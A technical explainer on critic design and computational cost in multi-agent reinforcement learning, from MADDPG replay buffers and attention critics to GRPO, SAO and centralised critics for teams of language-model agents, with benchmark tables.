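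Within those updates, gradient steps for the critics and actors took 18% of the time, computing the targets took 21%, and fetching batches from the replay buffer took 61%. In their code, every agent has its own buffer and every agent's update reads from all of them, so one round of updates with a batch size of 1,024 needs about 9,000 reads with 3 agents and 2.4 million with 48. These reads are at random locations in memory, which makes poor use of the processor's cache. The time for computing targets grew about fourfold each time the number of agents doubled, consistent with the $N^2$ count.

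A companion study, *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (Gogineni, Wei and colleagues, 2023), tested reading adjacent transitions together. The program picks about 170 random positions instead of 1,024 and takes the six transitions around each. Fetching became about 27% faster, and total training time with 12 agents fell by 10.2%, with no significant loss of reward. Adjacent transitions are correlated, though, so reward might fall on a harder task.

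Much of the 61% probably comes from how the program stores its data. A buffer that keeps each joint transition as a single record, with one batch for the whole team, would avoid most of the reads. *Characterizing Speed Performance of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also profiled MADDPG and found that passing information between agents was not the main source of delay. With small networks like these, an inefficient data layout can add more running time than the critics do, so it is worth timing the program before redesigning the algorithm.

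### Critics that take in less

The simplest way to reduce computation is to train one critic instead of $N$. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (2020) replaces MADDPG's separate centralised critics with one global critic, whose number of weights grows in proportion to $N$, and reports that this method always trained faster. A shared critic can also perform worse. Jensen and Goppelsroeder tried one centralised critic for groups of cooperating agents in predator-prey, updating a few agents at a time. Their method converged to a total reward of around 5, compared with around 10 for the original independent DDPG.

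Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept a critic for each agent but shortened its input with attention, a method by which a network learns how much weight to give each item in a list. Their algorithm, MAAC, computes agent $i$'s value as follows:

1. A small network encodes each agent's observation and action as a vector $e_j$.
2. The critic scores every other agent by comparing $e_j$ with $e_i$, and turns the scores into weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one.
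3. It adds up the other agents' encodings, after a learned transformation into vectors $v_j$, using those weights.
4. A final network computes the value from agent $i$'s own encoding and that sum.

In symbols,

$$Q_i = f_i\Big(e_i, \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j v_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_j \propto \exp\left(e_j^\top W_k^\top W_q \, e_i\right),$$

where the matrices $W_k$ and $W_q$ are learned. If three other agents score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The sum has the same length however many agents there are, so $f_i$ does not grow with the team. The critics still compare every pair of agents, but each comparison involves only two short vectors. All the agents share the attention matrices, even when they are rivals, because learning several related value functions together is an ordinary multi-task problem.

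Iqbal and Sha tested MAAC on a task in which hunters collect treasure and deliver it to agents acting as banks. They compared it with a version of MADDPG that used the same soft actor-critic learning rule and about the same number of weights, with six runs each. MAAC's reward was 17% higher with 4 agents, 98% higher with 8 and 208% higher with 12. These are differences in reward, not training time, so MADDPG's long input makes learning harder as well as slower.

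A second task, Rover-Tower, pairs each of four blind rovers with a random tower that sends it directions. MAAC learned to give nearly all its attention weight to the right tower, and its performance held steady as Iqbal and Sha added agents, while the MADDPG version got worse. Giving every other agent equal weight failed in Rover-Tower but did about as well as learned attention on the treasure task and on cooperative navigation, where the two averaged −1.76 and −1.74. So in the treasure task, the fixed-length summary seems to have mattered more than choosing whom to attend to. Plain DDPG also did surprisingly well there, so the critics may not have needed much information about the other agents.

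Jensen and Goppelsroeder cut the input by distance instead. With batch size $b$, hidden width $h$, $l$ layers, and observations and actions of $o$ and $a$ numbers, they put the cost of one round of critic updates at

$$N b\left[N(o+a)h + l h^2\right] \;\text{ for MADDPG and }\; N b\left[k(o+a)h + l h^2\right] \;\text{ for } k \text{ nearby agents.}$$

If each critic in the earlier 30-agent example takes input only from its own agent and that agent's two nearest neighbours, the critics' total weights fall from 1.45 million to about 257,000. Finding the neighbours takes 435 distance calculations per time step. That number also grows with $N^2$, but the 100 steps between updates need only 43,500 of these short calculations, while passing one batch of 1,024 through MADDPG's critics takes more than a billion multiplications. In an informal timing on unnamed hardware, the neighbourhood version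 ran faster than MADDPG, and its lead widened beyond 45 agents.

Choosing a critic's inputs by distance works well only if the agents that matter are close. In Rover-Tower, the relevant tower could be anywhere, so a nearest-neighbour critic would often leave it out. Jensen and Goppelsroeder suggest replacing physical distance with a learned measure of relevance, which would make their method similar to attention. Communication between neighbours can also replace the central trainer. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) describes earlier work in which each agent keeps its own critic and averages its parameters with those of the agents it is connected to.

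Mean-field critics replace the other agents' actions with an average over the neighbours, $Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i)$. If three of an agent's four neighbours push and one waits, $\bar{a}_i$ is 0.75 for pushing and 0.25 for waiting. In our example the average has 5 numbers, whether there are 4 neighbours or 400. It doesn't record which neighbour took which action. This is harmless when the agents are interchangeable, but the failure of equal weights in Rover-Tower suggests it may hurt in teams where one partner matters more than the rest.

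Factored critics, such as those in DOP and FACMAC, also avoid the quadratic growth if the agents share one critic that takes a single agent's history and action as input. The team needs only one mixing network, though that network still grows with the number of agents.

### Samples, gradients and hours

Training uses environment samples (the time steps the agents experience), gradient computation (the work of updating the networks) and wall-clock time (how long the run takes). An algorithm can use less of one but more of another.

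MADDPG saves samples by reusing old data. At its usual settings, it draws 1,024 transitions after every 100 new ones, so it uses each about ten times on average. MAAC makes four such updates per 100 steps and uses each transition about 40 times, so it learns more from each sample but needs more gradient computation. MAPPO makes repeated passes over each batch and uses each transition about as many times as MADDPG does, but it needs a large new batch for every round of updates.

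Researchers commonly allow for this by giving on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh data, more experience. Bhustali and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO for 20 million steps on their maintenance problems, and QMIX and VDN for 2.5 million. The extra experience isn't always necessary. In the first version of their paper, Yu and colleagues limited MAPPO and QMIX to the smaller number of samples used for a third method, RODE, and MAPPO still beat QMIX on 19 of 23 StarCraft maps.

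PPO's advantage is clearer in wall-clock time, because it can fill its batch from many copies of the environment at once. Yu and colleagues used one desktop machine with a 64-core processor and an RTX 3090. On the particle-world tasks, MAPPO trained about ten times faster than the off-policy methods, but much of that lead comes from the set-up, since MAPPO ran 128 environments in parallel and the others ran one. MAPPO needed at most 5 GB of GPU memory for StarCraft and 13 GB for Hanabi.

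Off-policy methods can also run parallel environments, but they gain less from them. In *Characterizing Speed Performance of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adding simulator threads left the time for each of MADDPG's gradient steps unchanged but increased the number of steps in each update phase. Data collection became faster, but the update phases became longer. Making fewer updates per sample would shorten them, but it would also reduce the sample efficiency that was the reason for choosing MADDPG.

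### Simulators on the graphics card

Most environments used to run on the main processor (CPU) while the networks ran on the graphics card (GPU). In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote common multi-agent environments to run on the GPU too. Thousands of copies of an environment can then run in parallel, and moving data between the two processors no longer takes time. The table gives the environments' speeds in steps per second, with agents acting at random.

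| Task | Original, one copy | GPU version, one copy | GPU version, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 83,000 | 5,500 | 40 million |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 83 | 540 | 2.7 million |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 150 | 190,000 |

A single copy of cooperative navigation runs slower on the GPU, so the gain there comes entirely from running many copies at once. At these speeds, ten million steps on 27m_vs_30m take more than four days with one copy of the original StarCraft game and under a minute with 10,000 copies of SMAX, the GPU version. SMAX approximates the game with simpler dynamics instead of running it, so scores on the two aren't interchangeable.

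Training speeds up less than simulation, because the networks still have to be updated. Rutherford and colleagues measured a PPO run as 31 times faster on SMAX than on the original StarCraft benchmark and 14 times faster on the particle world. Their headline figure of 12,500 times is the time per run when one GPU trains many runs side by side. Running them together is useful for repeating an experiment with many random seeds, but it does not make any one run finish sooner.

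| Environment | PPO, minutes per run | Q-learning, minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| SMAX | 10 | 60 |
| Overcooked | 1 | 10 |
| Particle world | 1.5 | 2 |
| Hanabi | 450 | not run |

PPO was the faster method in this comparison, even though it was mostly MAPPO, which uses a centralised state-value critic. The comparison doesn't include MADDPG. Rutherford and colleagues left Q-learning out of Hanabi and the largest SMAX maps because the replay buffer took up too much GPU memory.

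The memory a replay buffer needs grows with the number of agents. In the earlier example, one transition for one agent is 42 numbers: two observations, an action and a reward. At four bytes per number, a buffer of a million joint transitions takes 0.5 GB for 3 agents and 5 GB for 30. A PPO batch of 25 steps from each of 128 environments takes about 16 MB for 30 agents.

Fast simulators also make gradient computation a tighter limit on training than the number of samples. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) gives times for ten million frames on a 9950X desktop processor with 128 parallel environments. PPO took 400 seconds, deep Q-learning 1,200 and soft actor-critic 2,400, and the simulation accounted for only about 10 seconds of each. When simulation is this fast, an algorithm that computes more gradients in order to use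 fewer samples loses more time than it saves. The centralised versions of Q-learning and soft actor-critic converged much like the decentralised ones but were slower by a factor roughly equal to the number of agents. PPO also scaled better with independent models than with one large centralised model.

None of this helps when experience can't be collected faster. A physical robot collects data only in real time, and some simulators are slow or have no GPU version.

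### The largest teams

Researchers have used full joint-action critics only with small teams. Iqbal and Sha tested up to 12 agents in the treasure task. Gogineni and colleagues profiled up to 48, but they measured speed, not how well the agents learned.

Learned policies can control far more agents if nothing in them depends on the size of the whole team. The policy in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) steered 20,000 agents on a map of 256 by 256 cells. The largest group of agents linked by competition for the same cells averaged about 4 during training and 3,641 in that run. The result is evidence that a policy trained on local conflicts can transfer to a crowd, but it does not show that a critic can be trained over 20,000 agents.

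The method needs extra computation while the agents act, because it runs repeated updates to allocate contested cells. With 600 agents on a 32-by-32 map, an accelerated form of these updates raised tasks completed per step from 6.58 to 9.77 without retraining. With 2,500 agents on a 64-by-64 map, it raised them from 7.71 to 11.49. More updates bring further gains but slow every step, so a very large team can need heavy computation during execution even if its training needed little.

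## Critics for teams of language-model agents

Most of the actors discussed so far are small networks that choose among a few moves, and their critics are small too. Researchers now also train teams of large language models that write messages to one another and operate software tools. The critic is then often a large language model as well, so it adds a lot of computation even in a team of two. Many researchers have dropped the critic and instead judge each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task.

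### When an action is a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a complete reply as one action, because rewards usually depend on the whole reply. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the policy gradient works as before.

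With 100,000 possible tokens and replies of 160 tokens, a language-model agent has $10^{800}$ possible replies, so COMA's counterfactual baseline, which averages over all of an agent's alternative actions, is impossible to compute exactly. MADDPG's actors can't directly follow the critic's gradient because text is discrete. The practical choice is a critic that estimates $V$ from the text so far.

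Such a critic takes a lot of memory. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, in a textbook on training language models, lists four models in the usual PPO set-up: the policy, a frozen copy of it, a reward model and the critic, which is itself a large language model. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the critic essentially doubles the memory needed for training. A policy with 30 billion weights takes 60 GB at two bytes per weight, and a critic of the same size takes another 60 GB. If every agent in a team has its own model, one centralised critic adds one more, while decentralised critics add one per agent.

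Data also take a lot of computation to generate, since a single attempt at a task can use thousands of tokens. The only reward may be a pass or fail for the whole team at the end.

### GRPO: a group average in place of the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024, needs no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward $R_k$ minus the group's average $\bar{R}$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

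$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and earns a reward of 1 for each program that passes its tests. If two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the passing attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the failing ones get −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

The group average serves as an estimate of $V$ at the start of the task. A baseline should be independent of the action, but this average includes the attempt's own reward. Before the division by $\sigma_R$, this makes the average gradient one-eighth smaller in a group of eight but does not change its direction. A bigger problem is that the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight.

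GRPO also does not identify which part of an attempt went wrong. Suppose one of the failing attempts went well for three turns, and then the model deleted its finished program. Before the division, GRPO gives −0.25 to every turn. A critic might estimate the chance of success as 0.25 at the start and 0.7 after the third turn. With no discounting, its temporal-difference errors are +0.45 for the first three turns together and −0.7 for the deletion. These errors also sum to −0.25, but they attribute the failure to the deletion.

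Group averages can provide values for later turns only if the agents also make several attempts from each later point. For $n$ agents, $K$ attempts from every point and $H$ turns, Liu and colleagues put the number of replies the models must generate at

$$\frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}.$$

Two agents that play four turns once generate 8 replies. With $K = 2$ branches at each turn they generate 60, and with $K = 4$ they generate 680. Liu and colleagues calculate that branching over $H$ turns reduces the gradient variance at turn $t$, counting from zero, by a factor of $K^{H-t}$, but they assume that all the branches are independent. Branches that share a first reply provide evidence about only that reply, so the real reduction at the first turn is smaller.

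### Long and uneven runs

Group averages work best when attempts are short and similar in length. In agent tasks, one attempt may take a few minutes and another several hours, and GRPO can't train on a group until the slowest attempt finishes. Many training systems keep updating the model in the meantime, so the faster attempts end up coming from an outdated policy. Hou and colleagues also point out that a live environment often allows only one attempt at each task.

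Comparing attempts is even harder in teams, because an agent's prompt includes messages from its teammates, so the attempts in a group may contain quite different prompts after a few turns. *MAS-OPD* (2026) notes that conventional GRPO compares them anyway. An agent that replied sensibly to a confused message can then get a lower score than one that replied badly to a clear message. The Decoder's coverage of M-GRPO, a variant for a main agent with helpers, describes another difficulty. The main agent works throughout, but the helpers run only when needed and their number varies with the task.

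SAO, a method from Hou and colleagues, makes one attempt per task instead of a group of attempts, trains on it as soon as it ends, and uses a critic as the baseline. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, and gave both methods the same protection against outdated data. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved on two mathematics tests and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

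| Training method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |
| SAO, critic updated once per batch instead of twice | 95.0 | 69.8 | – |
| SAO, all the critic's weights trained | 90.6 | 74.5 | – |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 | – |

The critic helped only when the researchers trained it carefully. SAO normally freezes the critic's attention layers, and without freezing them it did worse than GRPO on AIME. With one critic update per batch, it did slightly worse on BeyondAIME. SAO also trained on 128 different tasks per batch, while GRPO trained on 16 and made eight attempts at each, so part of SAO's lead may come from the greater variety of tasks.

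The best-known model whose training returned to a critic is GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai's team switched to PPO, which uses a critic to judge each attempt individually. Hou and colleagues' paper, whose two lead authors did the work as interns at Z.ai, supports this. It reports that SAO was part of the reinforcement learning that trained GLM-5.2 for agent tasks. SAO is a close relative of PPO that ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much, whereas PPO clips them. However, the published comparisons with GRPO use the 30-billion-weight model, while GLM-5.2 has 750 billion weights. They also involve a single agent, so they don't test whether a critic should take in a whole team's information.

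### One score for the whole team

One reason to train agents together is that an agent can learn not to cooperate when its partner is fixed. *MAPoRL* (2025), which trained language-model agents jointly, illustrates this with a toy game of 10 or 20 turns. An agent tended to avoid collaborating when it learned alongside a fixed partner that collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Agents that learned together collaborated much more often.

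The simplest way to assign credit in joint training is to give every agent the same team score. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Liang and colleagues, introduced MAGRPO, which does this by applying GRPO to groups of attempts by the whole team. All the agents in an attempt get the same advantage, and the 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists free-riding by agents that contribute nothing as a limitation of the method.

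Shared scores can still work well on small problems. In an example from Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), four agents share one copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-weight model. Each agent holds a number from 1 to 99, and the agents exchange messages until one of them submits all four numbers in order. They are trained on the team's reward minus a penalty for the tokens they generate. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the example, the average success rate rose from 6.6% over the first five of 75 updates to 82.3% over the last five, while the tokens per attempt fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 problems it had not trained on. An untrained team given eight tries at each problem solved 37.5% and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. Training takes about five hours on two H200 graphics cards and costs roughly $50.

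Averaging a shared reward over all agents' actions can skew their advantages when some agents act more often than others. For example, if a planner and a searcher make two attempts at a task, they might earn a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The planner acts once in each attempt, while the searcher acts once in the success and nine times in the failure. The average reward over all 12 actions is 0.17, so the planner's advantages are +0.83 and −0.17. Measured against the planner's own average of 0.5, they are +0.5 and −0.5. The survey describes work that found GRPO unstable with several agents and restored convergence by normalising each agent's advantages separately.

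Zhao et al. (2026), in *Stronger-MAS*, go further and form groups by agent and by turn. On long planning tasks, their teams reached 96.0% to 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.0% to 47.0% for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. Average gains were smaller in coding (4 to 8 percentage points) and mathematics (9 to 18). These results favour training a team over training one agent, but do not test the team with a critic.

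Some researchers leave out the critic because it is hard to train. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) calls learning one "both difficult and costly" and adds that a critic may fit an inaccurate reward model, especially early in training. Group averages also inherit the reward model's errors, but a critic adds errors of its own.

### Counterfactual credit

Counterfactual credit seems to be rare in this field. The survey lists one method that uses Shapley values, which average how much an agent adds to the team's result over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose a planner alone succeeds 20% of the time, a coder alone 40% and both together 80%. The planner adds 20 points if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 30. The coder adds 40 points if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, so its value is 50. The two values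 add up to the team's 80% success rate.

The method combines this credit with the team's reward and a reward for using tools well. Computing Shapley values exactly requires a result for every possible sub-team, which means 16 results for four agents and 1,024 for ten. Each result may need several attempts, and attempts are scarce with language models. A learned critic could replace some of them, as it does in COMA, but it would have to estimate the value of replies that the agents never gave.

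### A centralised critic

A centralised critic can take the whole team's transcript as input during training, while each agent keeps its own short prompt. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) argues that access to the full transcript lets the critic learn patterns that no single role can detect, such as repeated reviews that add nothing or coding that starts before the requirements are settled.

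Very few studies have trained the same team of language models with and without a critic. The most direct comparison comes from Liu and colleagues in Amato's group at Northeastern University. They trained pairs of agents five times with each of three methods: MAGRPO, decentralised critics and one centralised critic. On two writing tasks, both agents were copies of Qwen3-1.7B. On a coding task, a 3-billion-weight model wrote helper functions for a 4-billion-weight model over two turns. On two building tasks in Minecraft, models of the same two sizes worked together for four turns. The table gives scores in per cent. For the building tasks, the score is the overlap between what the agents built and what they should have built.

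| Task | Single larger model, GRPO | Single larger model, critic | Team, MAGRPO | Team, decentralised critics | Team, centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Expanding abstracts | 91.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Coding | 61.8 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Building letters | 46.1 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Building a house under attack | 54.6 | 55.9 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

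The choice of critic hardly mattered on the writing tasks. The reward there depends on the length of the texts, the similarity of their wording and the number of transition words, so high scores are poor evidence of good writing. On the coding tasks, MAGRPO did about as well as the centralised critic but took around 5,000 steps to settle, compared with 2,000 for the centralised critic. The clearest difference was in building letters in Minecraft, where the centralised critic scored 18 points more than MAGRPO. For the Minecraft tasks, Liu and colleagues had cut MAGRPO's groups from four attempts to two, because the number of replies grows quickly with the number of turns.

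Decentralised critics did worst on all three of the longer or sparser tasks, and did not converge in Minecraft. In the small cooperative games that Lyu and colleagues tested, by contrast, they usually did as well as centralised critics or better. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on the longer or sparser tasks to non-stationarity, which builds up over the four turns. All three methods used the same learning rate, so tuning each separately might have narrowed the gaps.

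The team with a centralised critic did not always beat one larger model, which did better at building the house. The team led by 13 points in coding, but this lead is hard to interpret because the single model had only one turn and so got no feedback on its program. The team was faster, though, taking 1.8 seconds to summarise a post while the single model took 4.0 seconds.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) introduces BCMAAC, which gives each agent a small extra network that keeps a running summary of what the agent knows. During training, this network uses correct answers from the simulator to learn to predict hidden facts, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge, and what kind of action the partner will take. The centralised critic takes the two agents' summaries as input instead of the full text of their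 histories, so it can be small.

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen3-4B agents on six tasks. The table gives average scores in per cent over five training runs.

| Task | Test problems | Single agent with a critic | Team, plain centralised critic | Team, BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
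| Answering questions from two languages | 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Answering questions from tables and text | 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Organising files | 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

The plain centralised critic did worse than a single agent on two of the six tasks. In the file task, one agent can only look at files and the other can only change them, so the team uses turns to pass on information that a single agent would already have. BCMAAC did best on every task, but its actors also receive the summaries, so the gain may come from better-informed actors as much as from a better critic. The test sets are very small, and Chen and colleagues did not compare against MAGRPO or any other method that trains a team without a critic.
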